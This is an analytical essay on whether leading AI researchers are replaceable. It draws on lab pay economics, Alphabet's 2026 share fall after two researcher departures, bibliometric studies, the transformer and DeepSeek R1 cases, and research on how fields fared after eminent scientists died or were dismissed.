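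If she would otherwise join Lab Y, she is worth twice as much to Lab X. Its chance of winning would be 49% without her and 51% with her, so it could rationally pay up to $2 billion. Half of that is for keeping her away from its rival, so in principle a lab could pay a researcher well even if it gave her nothing useful to do. This motive is hard to document because a company has little reason to admit to it, but the same arithmetic applies to a lab that intends no harm and only considers what will happen if it loses the bidding.

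Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to complete trades slightly before their competitors, with almost no benefit to society. The comparison fits best when rival labs are closely matched and working on the same ideas. If a researcher makes a discovery that nobody else would have made for years, her effect on the field could be close to her value to her employer.

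A researcher's effect on the field could be greater than their value to their employer. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT models and many others now use it. Google's competitors gained a great deal from work they hadn't paid for, so whatever Google paid the transformer's inventors, their value to Google was only part of their effect on the field. A lab that keeps its discoveries secret helps its competitors less, though they may still learn about those discoveries when staff leave.

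What a researcher who worries about AI can learn from a high offer depends on her worry. If she fears that powerful systems will arrive too soon, she needs to know how much sooner they would arrive because of her work, and a high offer is weak evidence of that. If she thinks one lab would handle such systems much more safely than another, she cares a great deal which lab wins, and the labs' bids are a better guide to how much her choice could change.

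### Alphabet's share price in June 2026

Investors appeared to put a far higher price on leading researchers than the labs do. Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, announced on 17 June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. On 19 June, John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Alphabet's shares closed down 5.08% on Monday 22 June, a loss of $225 billion in market value (Kim, 2026, *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*).

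Kim's figure for the loss fits the closing price best. Other estimates are higher. Financial Express puts the loss at $250–270 billion during the day, when the shares were down 6–7%. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* gives $264 billion for a closing fall of around 5%, but that amount matches a fall of about 6%, so it probably comes from earlier in the day.

If we attributed the whole loss to the two departures, each man would have been worth more than $110 billion to Alphabet. That is about 75 times the largest pay package in press reports, an offer to Andrew Tulloch of up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. If Alphabet's management had believed this, it should have been willing to pay each man tens of billions of dollars to stay. Kim reports that the investment website Motley Fool also found it hard to justify the loss by two people leaving.

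**The first announcement.** Investors had already had a chance to react to Shazeer's departure alone. Alphabet's shares fell 3% on 17 June, the day he announced it, according to Raghunath. Some of that fall may have been a response to the news, depending on when investors learned of it that day. On 18 June the shares slipped 0.42% before the market opened but closed up 1.17%, Ehsan reports. Cramer thought it strange that they hadn't fallen. Even if the news caused all of the 17 June fall, the shares were only about 2% lower after two days.

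If the fall on 22 June measured the value of lost research, one would expect investors to care more about Shazeer's departure than Jumper's. Shazeer helped lead the models on which Alphabet's AI products depend, whereas Jumper was best known for work on proteins. More plausibly, investors began to see a pattern after the second departure. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Quartz that the two exits were raising the concern that Google was "losing the war for talent at the frontier of AI."

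Some investors also inferred that both men thought OpenAI and Anthropic were now ahead, according to Kim. If so, the share price fell because the departures suggested that Google had fallen behind, and it would have fallen even if Google could replace both men the next day. Motley Fool suggested that the men may have moved simply because their new employers offered more money.

American stock markets were closed on 19 June for a public holiday, so the price on 22 June also reflected everything else investors had learned since the previous Thursday. On Sunday the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who suggested that AI models were becoming commodities and that businesses should rely less on the main providers. That would be bad for any company that spends heavily on its own models.

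Shares in other large technology companies fell on the same day. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026), a Reuters report written while the market was open, lists Alphabet down 6%, Amazon down 4.8%, Meta and Microsoft down around 3% each, and SpaceX down more than 10%. David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, blamed "ongoing anxiety" about technology companies' spending on AI. Most chip-related shares rose, and the memory maker Micron gained 5.8%. This fits Wagner's explanation, because chip makers receive the money that the technology companies spend, although Micron had also announced an agreement with Anthropic.

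Amazon, Meta and Microsoft hadn't lost Shazeer or Jumper. If whatever hurt their shares hurt Alphabet's equally, it accounts for between half and four-fifths of Alphabet's 6% fall. The remaining one to three percentage points, or roughly $50–130 billion, would reflect news about Alphabet itself. This is a crude estimate from midday prices, and Alphabet may have been more exposed than the others to worries about spending.

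Investors had reasons besides the departures to worry about Alphabet. According to Financial Express, it had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October, and its first-quarter free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had fallen 47% from a year earlier. IBTimes UK's *Google Stock Dips as Alphabet Loses Top AI Talents* adds European regulation and lawsuits to the list. Investors already knew about most of this, so it doesn't easily explain why the shares fell that day, though the departures may have made them take it more seriously. Alphabet also announced some good news, a partnership with the film studio A24 that included a $75 million investment.

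The investment research firm Morningstar kept its estimate of Alphabet's value at $433 a share. In Morningstar's *Alphabet*, analysts call the lower share price a buying opportunity. They argue that Alphabet still has its own chips, data centres, models and products such as Search and YouTube, and that it can sell compute to Anthropic while keeping Gemini competitive. Alphabet can therefore earn money from Anthropic's success even after losing Jumper to it.

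Morningstar's estimate is a judgement about the whole company, so it doesn't show that Google could easily replace either researcher. Alphabet was worth about $4.4 trillion before the fall. If Shazeer's departure had cost it $10 billion, a hundred times a $100 million pay package, its value would have fallen by only about 0.2%. A drop that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the share price, which had risen 1.17% the day after he announced he was leaving.

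OpenAI and Anthropic were also not yet publicly traded, so there were no stock prices to show whether the value Alphabet lost had moved to these rivals. Ehsan suggests watching whether Google releases Gemini models more slowly in the second half of 2026. The release schedule would be more direct evidence of what Shazeer contributed, although a slowdown could have other causes.

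## Did a few people make the main advances, and would others have made them?

Noam Shazeer owes much of his fame to "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper he wrote with seven colleagues at Google. Even if a few people like him made most of the advances in AI, the field might have lost only a few months without them if other researchers were close behind.

### Unequal output in research

In most sciences, a small minority of researchers writes a large share of the papers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists in *Chemical Abstracts* and the contributions of physicists in a historical table of their subject. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that about 60% of these contributors appeared only once, and that the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one. Under this rule, for every 100 people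 with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

This rule became known as Lotka's law. Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, gives the more general form 1/nᵃ, where a is often close to 2. If the original rule held exactly and nobody wrote more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with ten or more papers would have made about 45% of all contributions.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, looked for the same kind of inequality in a much larger sample. They counted the articles that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals in each of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. In every field, a power law, the family of curves that includes Lotka's law, fitted the counts better than a bell curve. In agriculture, a bell curve would predict about 35 researchers with ten or more articles, but there were 460.

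It was easy to find a curve that fit these data better than a bell curve, because the sample included only people who had published at least one article in these journals, and they averaged just under two. A bell curve with that average would put many people below one article, although nobody in the sample had published fewer than one. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme inequality may have come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance.

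Paper counts also partly measure credit rather than contribution. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit for an article, whatever they had done. A professor who puts her name on one paper by each of her ten students is credited with ten articles, and each student with one, even if the students had all the ideas. Citations have a similar problem, because researchers often cite papers they have seen others cite.

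Early success can also make later success more likely. In 1976, Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* that this process could account for Lotka's law. Suppose 100 equally able researchers start their careers together, and each one's chance of winning a new grant is proportional to the number of papers she already has. A few who are lucky early on will end up with far more papers than the rest.

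At a frontier lab, compute could have the same effect as the grants. A researcher whose first large experiment succeeds will probably get more chips for her next one. Her record after five years would then be partly due to those chips, and another researcher with the same chips might have done nearly as well.

### The eight authors of the transformer paper

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that Shazeer wrote with seven others, introduced the transformer. A footnote lists each author's contribution. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, with self-attention, which lets a model compare all the words directly. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Shazeer proposed the form of attention that the paper uses. He also proposed a way to represent each word's position and the idea of running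 several attention calculations in parallel.

Niki Parmar built and tested many variants. Llion Jones tried other variants, wrote the first version of the code and made the model run efficiently. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced that code with a new library, which improved the results and sped up the team's research. According to the same footnote, all eight contributed equally and are listed in random order.

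We can't split the credit for work like this into eight parts. The others would have had nothing to build or test without the original proposal, but the proposal would have changed little if nobody had found a version that worked well. Finding that version took the skills of several people.

The eight authors also relied on earlier work from outside the group. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention to machine translation in 2014 by adding it to a recurrent network. In 2016 Uszkoreit and three other researchers used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The transformer also needed two techniques for training networks with many layers, which groups at Microsoft and in Toronto had published in 2015 and 2016.

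Facebook's researchers were also trying to replace recurrent networks. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper appeared, they published a translation model that used no recurrence. It combined attention with convolutions, which process a few neighbouring words at a time. The researchers might have dropped convolutions a year later and arrived at something like the transformer, or they might have spent several years improving the convolutions.

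### Dividing up algorithmic progress

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the transformer and other innovations contributed to the efficiency of training language models. The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and others that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the compute to match a model built with 2012 methods.

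The researchers expressed each innovation's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method achieves the same performance as the old one with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. To measure these gains, they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and checked how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most components gave a gain of less than 2.

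The gains also overlapped. The researchers compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. The gains from the separate changes multiplied to a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold increase when they tested all the changes together.

At this small scale, the researchers could explain very little of the factor of 22,000. They next trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers then extrapolated these trends to the amount of compute developers were using in 2023.

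| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
| All of these together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each gain's share is measured as a fraction of the logarithm of the total. A hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold gain, because it equals two tenfold gains multiplied together.

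The second row refers to a 2022 DeepMind paper, often called Chinchilla after the model it describes. It found that developers should increase a model's size and its training data equally as they get more compute. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 that they put more of the compute into size, partly because their experiments used small models. So some of the gain came from correcting a mistake by other leading researchers. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers had followed the 2020 advice, although they acknowledge that nobody knows whether this is true for many models.

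Eight people wrote the transformer paper and 22 wrote the Chinchilla paper. By these estimates, 30 authors were responsible for the two innovations behind 88% of the progress. That is strong evidence of concentration, but the 88% figure is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The LSTM might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning it as they have spent tuning transformers.

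The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain. Better selection of training data, which the researchers did not test, could account for some of the difference. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before models that reason at length became common. They cite an estimate that the switch to such models was equivalent to another tenfold increase in training compute.

Even if the 352-fold estimate is accurate, the field would have lost less than that without the transformer's inventors. The estimate compares the transformer with the kind of LSTM researchers could have built in 2012, and they are unlikely to have kept using it until 2023. They might have improved Facebook's convolutional model or found a better recurrent network. If the best alternative had been 50 times as efficient as the old LSTM, the transformer would have been only about seven times as efficient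 as that alternative.

Much of the 352 also came from the people who paid for and built larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77 for 2017 compute budgets. It grew after that mainly because developers trained larger models.

If a method is useful only at large scale, discovering it early may not help much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. Suppose one lab discovers such a method in 2020, but no lab has enough compute to use it until 2023. Another lab that discovers it in 2022 loses nothing by finding it two years later.

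On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can look unimpressive in small experiments. Someone has to decide to spend a lot of compute on them before there is good evidence that they work. If leading researchers are much better at making that decision, they may matter a great deal even when the idea has already been published.

### Long lists of contributors

Recent model reports credit far more people than the transformer paper did. OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT model had four authors, and its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 names more than 500 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000.

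These numbers are evidence of how much labour a frontier model takes, but they are little evidence of how much any one person contributed, because someone who directed the training run and someone who spent a month checking data each get one line in the list. Labs also choose whom to include, so Google's longer list doesn't mean that Gemini took six times as many people as Llama.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a model that works through problems step by step, is more informative. It names nearly 200 people and lists 18 of them as core contributors. If that division is fair, about one in ten had a leading part. But 18 is still a large group, and the paper doesn't show whether two or three of them made most of the important decisions.

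The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues leaves out much of what the other contributors do, because it covers only the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level. Engineers who make thousands of chips work together may not reduce that number at all, but the lab couldn't train the model without them. The Flash Attention technique saves time and energy without changing the number of calculations. Other techniques save little compute but make a long training run less likely to fail. Some of the most useful training takes place afterwards, when developers teach a model to follow instructions.

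The long lists are therefore compatible with the finding that a few ideas produced most of the gains in efficiency.

### Multiple discovery

Different people have often made the same discovery independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases. In examples quoted by Kelly (2010), five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them.

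In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton took this further by suggesting that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of Merton's examples was the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

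Cavendish's case is close to a world in which the first discoverer had never done the work. By about 1781 he had found the relation between voltage and current that we now call Ohm's law, but he didn't publish it. Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Somebody else did make the discovery, as Merton would have expected, but it took about 46 years, so losing the first discoverer can delay even an inevitable discovery by decades.

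*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argues that great scientists still matter, because although others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, it would have taken a considerable number of them. Suppose Anna would make five important discoveries in ten years, and without her, five other researchers would each make one of them. The field would still get all five, perhaps a little later, but a lab that hired one of those researchers instead of Anna would get only one.

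The evidence from multiple discovery has a serious weakness. We can't use a list of discoveries that several people made independently to work out how many discoveries only one person could have made. Once a researcher publishes a result, others have no reason to keep looking for it, so the historical record doesn't show whether they would have found it in three months or thirty years.

The cases on the list may also be less alike than they seem. Even in the famous example of the steamboat, Jouffroy's ran in 1783 and Fulton's in 1807, 24 years later.

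Merton pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He was objecting to funders who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by supporting only one or two teams on each problem. He warned that this could delay a seemingly inevitable discovery for a long time.

A simple calculation illustrates his point. Suppose ten teams work independently on a problem, and each has a 20% chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

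1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

The chance that two or more teams succeed is 62%, so more than one team would often make a discovery of this kind. If one team gives up, the chance that somebody solves the problem falls only to 87%, but if seven give up, it falls to 49%. Refusals to take a job similarly make a large difference only when many people refuse.

Frontier labs now publish less about their methods than Google did in 2017, which gives their rivals more reason to rediscover them. Outsiders also have a harder time telling whether two labs had the same idea independently or one learned it from the other.

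### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI announced that o1's results kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. But the company did not publish the training method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users.

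DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after the o1 preview. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview, it released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

The main ingredients were public before o1, and there is good evidence that DeepSeek was already working in this direction. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, DeepSeek published a paper on training a small model to solve mathematical problems. It introduced the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1, though at that point the method raised the model's score on a standard set of problems only from 46.8% to 51.7%. Researchers at Stanford and Google had also published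 a way to train a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022.

DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models for training. DeepSeek later denied doing this deliberately for R1, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models.

One of DeepSeek's experiments makes it less plausible that the company simply imitated o1. DeepSeek trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek evidently had a working method that didn't depend on copying o1's hidden reasoning line by line.

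But a lab can benefit from a rival's success without copying anything from it. Suppose DeepSeek had ten promising ideas in September 2024, only one of which would work, and each would cost $50 million to test properly. Testing them in random order would take 5.5 attempts on average and cost $275 million. Once OpenAI had announced that long reasoning and reinforcement learning worked well together, DeepSeek could test that idea first and spend $50 million.

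DeepSeek's earlier paper makes it likely that the lab would have continued this research even if OpenAI had never built o1, but it doesn't show how soon DeepSeek would have risked a large share of its compute on it. R1 might have appeared in the same month or a year later. If DeepSeek had hesitated, Google might have been first with a reasoning model, since it released an experimental one in December 2024.

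The case is therefore better evidence that other labs could repeat OpenAI's advance than that they would have made it independently. It is also evidence about OpenAI as a whole, so to judge how replaceable one of o1's inventors was, we would have to know what the rest of OpenAI would have done without that person.

### How far open models are behind

The four-month gap between o1 and R1 was fairly typical. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones.

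The inventors of a new method may bring it forward by more than four months. Developers of open models usually know that a closed lab has succeeded before they catch up, and they may also have read its papers, hired its former employees or trained on its models' outputs. They would have had none of this help if the closed lab had never made the advance.

Suppose a closed lab releases a new kind of model in January and an open developer matches it four months later, in May. That gap doesn't show how long the advance would have taken without the first lab. If nobody else had been working on the idea, the rest of the field might have needed two years to discover it. But if another closed lab had been about to release a similar model in February, the first lab was only one month ahead.

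The lag also depends on a lot besides knowledge. An open developer may understand a method within a week and then wait months for enough chips to use it. A closed lab may have finished its model long before releasing it, so the gap between release dates would understate how far behind the open developer is. Epoch AI also compares the models' overall abilities, so its estimate doesn't measure how long any particular method took to spread.

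The lag is more useful for estimating how long a closed lab can keep an advance to itself. If a researcher makes a discovery two years before the rest of the field would have, and open developers catch up in four months, those developers get it 20 months earlier than they would have without her. Someone who worries about powerful AI becoming widely available would have to count those 20 months as part of her effect, even if she only ever worked for a closed lab.

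## What happened in other sciences when leading scientists were suddenly lost?

Sudden deaths and political persecution in other sciences have come close to the ideal experiment to measure what a field loses without a leading researcher. That experiment, which nobody can run, would remove a few such researchers at random and compare their fields with others.

Ordinary resignations are weaker evidence than sudden losses, because people usually resign for reasons related to how the work is going. If a researcher leaves a lab because she can see that its next model will disappoint, outsiders blame her departure for a result that would have happened anyway. If she leaves just after a success, she may look easier to replace than she is, because the lab is still releasing products she helped to build.

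A sudden death, such as from a heart attack, is unrelated to how a scientist's research is going. If the scientist's colleagues then publish less than similar people who lost nobody, the death is probably the reason. A scientist who dies suddenly also has no time to choose a successor or hand over projects, which one with a long illness might do.

### Co-authors of life scientists who died

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. The study excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The 112 had published about 140 papers each and were among roughly the top 5% of their profession. They had coauthored papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty members, an average of 47 per scientist.

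The economists matched almost all of these co-authors with a similar person whose own eminent co-author was still alive. The two groups were at the same stage of their careers and had published at similar rates until the death. The study weighted each article by how often researchers cite its journal.

After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 4% to 13%). Some of the lost output was joint work that could no longer happen, but their output of articles written without the dead scientist also fell, by 5.3% (about 1% to 10%). The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. As a check, the economists assigned invented dates of death to the comparison group and found no effect.

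The 8.2% loss affected 47 people, so together they lost almost as much output as four of them would normally produce (47 × 8.2% = 3.9), in addition to whatever the dead scientist would have published alone.

Most of these collaborations were dormant, and on average the two scientists had last published together nine years before the death. This suggests that the losses did not come mainly from teams suddenly lacking a skill they needed. Frequent and recent co-authors also did not lose significantly more than the rest. Neither did co-authors at the same institution, although that result also includes the effect of anything the institution did to make up for the loss, such as hiring a successor.

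Working on similar subjects seems to have mattered more. The quarter of co-authors whose research was closest to the dead scientist's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6% for the others. Co-authors of the most heavily cited scientists lost about 11%, compared with 3% for the rest, but how much research funding the scientist had raised made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because the difference by subject is barely statistically significant and the difference by citations falls just short of significance.

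### Newcomers to the field

A scientist's death may not slow a field, even if the scientist's co-authors publish less. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, 185 of them suddenly. For each paper a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used software to find other articles on the same topic, and they counted each set of articles as a subfield.

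This gave 3,076 very narrow subfields, with an average of 76 articles each by the year of death. The economists compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. The table shows how the number of articles changed after a death, relative to the comparison subfields, with intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Articles in the subfield | Change | 95% confidence interval |
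|---|---|---|
| By the scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% | +3% to +15% |
| By both groups together | +5.2% | −1% to +11% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of all articles | +38% | +17% to +61% |

Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the articles, so their decline removed about two of every 100 articles, while other people added nearly eight. The interval for the total change includes zero, so the safest reading is that the subfields did no worse than the comparison group. Activity in both groups had peaked about two years before the death and was declining. The counts also exclude the dead scientist's own articles, so we can't tell whether the newcomers made up for those too. The main results hold for sudden deaths alone, though with less precision.

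Most of the additional articles came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, and very few came from the scientist's established rivals. The outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions, but they used newer ideas from elsewhere and relied less on the dead scientist's work.

It is less clear why outsiders had stayed away. Only three of the 452 scientists had recently sat on the panels that award federal grants, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. This fits their finding that work by outsiders increased more where the scientist had been most eminent. There is weaker evidence that fewer outsiders came when the scientist's former collaborators worked closely together or received much of the subfield's funding.

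The newcomers did not publish more in total. They wrote articles in the dead scientist's subfield instead of in other subfields, so part of the recovery was work that those other subfields lost. When a lab fills a job by hiring from a rival, the vacancy chain can likewise shift part of the loss to the rival.

The subfields that gained most from newcomers were also the ones where the scientist's influence had already been declining. The study therefore doesn't show that a subfield would have done better if the scientist had never worked in it. The scientists in this sample died at an average age of 61, so the results offer little guidance to someone deciding whether to start a job at 30.

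### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. About 18% of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, according to Times Higher Education. Some departments lost many people and others none, and the economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study how the dismissals affected students, colleagues and whole departments.

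**Students.** Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, found that doctoral students in mathematics depended heavily on the quality of their professors. An increase in quality of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five out of six, raised a student's chance of publishing a dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. It raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. Students whose supervisors had been highly cited suffered most from the dismissals.

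**Colleagues.** *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) covers all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Professors who lost good colleagues in their own department were no less productive afterwards, but those who lost good co-authors produced less. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The paper explains the contrast with students by noting that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university.

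*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists and Allied bombing affected university science departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. When a department lost 10% of its physical capital, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. The dismissal of a star scientist did much more damage than other dismissals, because stars attract other successful scientists.

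Weaker hiring could explain why a department's output fell for so long even though the professors who stayed were as productive as before. Suppose a department has ten professors, and its star publishes 20 papers a year while the others publish ten each. The star leaves and is replaced by someone who publishes ten. The other nine publish as much as before, so the department's total falls from 110 papers a year to 100. When two of the nine retire, the best candidates no longer want to come, so the department hires two people who publish seven each, and its total falls to 94. The department ends up losing 16 papers a year, although the star published only ten more than her immediate replacement.

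These estimates may exaggerate what a department would lose in normal times, because universities under the Nazi government could not freely recruit the best available people, who included many of the dismissed scientists. Germany's loss was also larger than the world's, because some of those scientists continued their work abroad. Richard Courant, for example, whom the regime forced out of Göttingen, built a leading mathematics institute in New York.

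### Inventors who lost a colleague

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, found that the deaths of ordinary inventors had a large effect on their co-inventors. Exceptional talent may therefore not fully explain the losses in the other studies, where most of the scientists were eminent. They combined tax and patent records for all American patent inventors from 1996 to 2012 and compared inventors whose co-inventor had died prematurely with similar inventors who had not lost one. The study included 4,714 such deaths, according to their 2015 draft.

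Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The losses occurred mainly in close-knit teams. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out both disruption to the employer and the loss of help from a more senior inventor as the main cause. They concluded that people who work together for a long time become more valuable to each other, and that a survivor has to rebuild that value with someone new.

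This makes a damaging loss weaker evidence of rare talent. Two inventors of average ability who have worked together for ten years can find each other hard to replace, even though a new employer could easily replace either of them. A researcher with an offer from a lab usually hasn't built up that kind of experience with its staff, and neither has the next-best candidate. The lab therefore loses less if she declines than it would if she joined and died ten years later.

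The studies give different answers partly because they measure different people's output. Co-authors and close teammates produced less for years, and departments that lost a star had lasting trouble attracting good successors. But when life scientists died, their subfields held up at least as well as comparable ones, because outsiders moved in and took the research in new directions. If AI research worked the same way, the replaceability claim would be roughly true for a researcher's narrow area but false for their closest collaborators.

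### Applying the results to AI labs

AI labs differ from medical schools in ways that could make a researcher's absence more or less harmful. Azoulay and colleagues warned in 2019 that their findings might not hold in industry or in fields that need expensive equipment.

Frontier labs can hire faster than universities, which may take a year or more to fill a senior post. Losing a leading researcher should therefore hurt a lab less, and for less time, than it hurts a university department. Fast hiring helps the field as a whole less, because the replacement may come from another lab.

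Labs also share code internally, so colleagues can keep using a researcher's code and look up the results of her experiments after she leaves. A life scientist's co-authors usually ran their own laboratories and had only what the scientist had published or told them. Sharing again reduces the AI lab's loss, but it helps least with people valued for their research taste, because colleagues can't look up which experiment such a person would have tried next. It also doesn't replace the experience of working together that inventors lost.

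Outsiders usually can't see that code. Newcomers in the life sciences could read everything the dead scientist had published, but someone outside a frontier lab may not know which problems its researchers were working on. Secrecy therefore makes newcomers less likely to make up for the loss of a researcher, which increases the field's loss.

The cost of compute has opposite effects on the field and the lab. A biologist can enter a new subfield with an ordinary grant, but few outsiders can pay for a large training run. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to take over more often where equipment is expensive, leaving fewer openings for new ideas. They could partly test this because some of their subfields relied heavily on large clinical trials. The effects in those subfields were similar in size to those elsewhere, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

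When a lab loses a leading researcher, compute should reduce the loss, because her successor can use the same chips. How much it helps depends on how far compute can make up for weaker judgement. Waldinger's finding that scientists mattered more than physical capital is a poor guide for frontier labs, because German science departments in the 1930s and 1940s needed far less equipment per scientist.

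The most important difference is that a researcher who leaves a lab usually joins a competitor. Suppose Labs X and Y would each produce 100 units of progress a year without Anna, and she adds two units wherever she works. If she dies while working at X, the field's total falls from 202 to 200. If she moves to Y, the total stays at 202, but X goes from two units ahead of Y to two units behind. So the studies of deaths overstate the field's loss when a researcher changes labs, and they may understate the damage to her old lab's competitive position.

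When a researcher turns down every frontier lab, the effect is closer to that of a death, since none of the labs gets her work. But if she goes to a university, she may still publish ideas that the labs can use or advise friends who work at them. The field loses most if she stops doing AI research altogether.

Leading AI researchers are also a more select group than the scientists in these studies. The top 5% of AI researchers would include many people whom frontier labs don't compete for. Co-authors of the most cited life scientists seem to have lost more than co-authors of other stars, so the average effect may understate the effect of losing one of the few people at the very top of AI. A researcher who directs a training run can also influence the work of hundreds of colleagues, while the average star in the life sciences had 47 co-authors over a whole career.

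The size of these effects is hard to apply to frontier labs because the studies count articles and patents. An 8% fall in articles doesn't mean that medicine advanced 8% more slowly, and the labs publish only part of what they learn.

Timing also makes the comparison difficult. After a scientist died, co-authors' output took three or four years to fall noticeably, perhaps because they were still using the scientist's last ideas and spending existing grants. AI labs don't wait for grants and run experiments faster, so the effects of a departure should appear sooner. But a lab could release good models for some time using the ideas of someone who had left.

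## What happened at AI labs that lost or hired leading researchers?

OpenAI has lost many of its best-known researchers and still makes some of the best AI models. That doesn't show it fully replaced them, because its models might have been better if they had stayed. Suppose a lab's next model would have scored 60 on a test if a researcher had stayed, but scores 57 because she left. The lab may still rank near the top, and outsiders can't tell how much her departure mattered because they see only the score of 57.

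The Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, combines tests of coding, science, general knowledge and office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, launched the fifth version of the index on 27 October 2026.

| Company | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 65 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 59 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 October 2026 | 58 |
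| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 27 October 2026 | 57 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 27 October 2026 | 50 |
| Meta | Its best model | 27 October 2026 | 50 at most |
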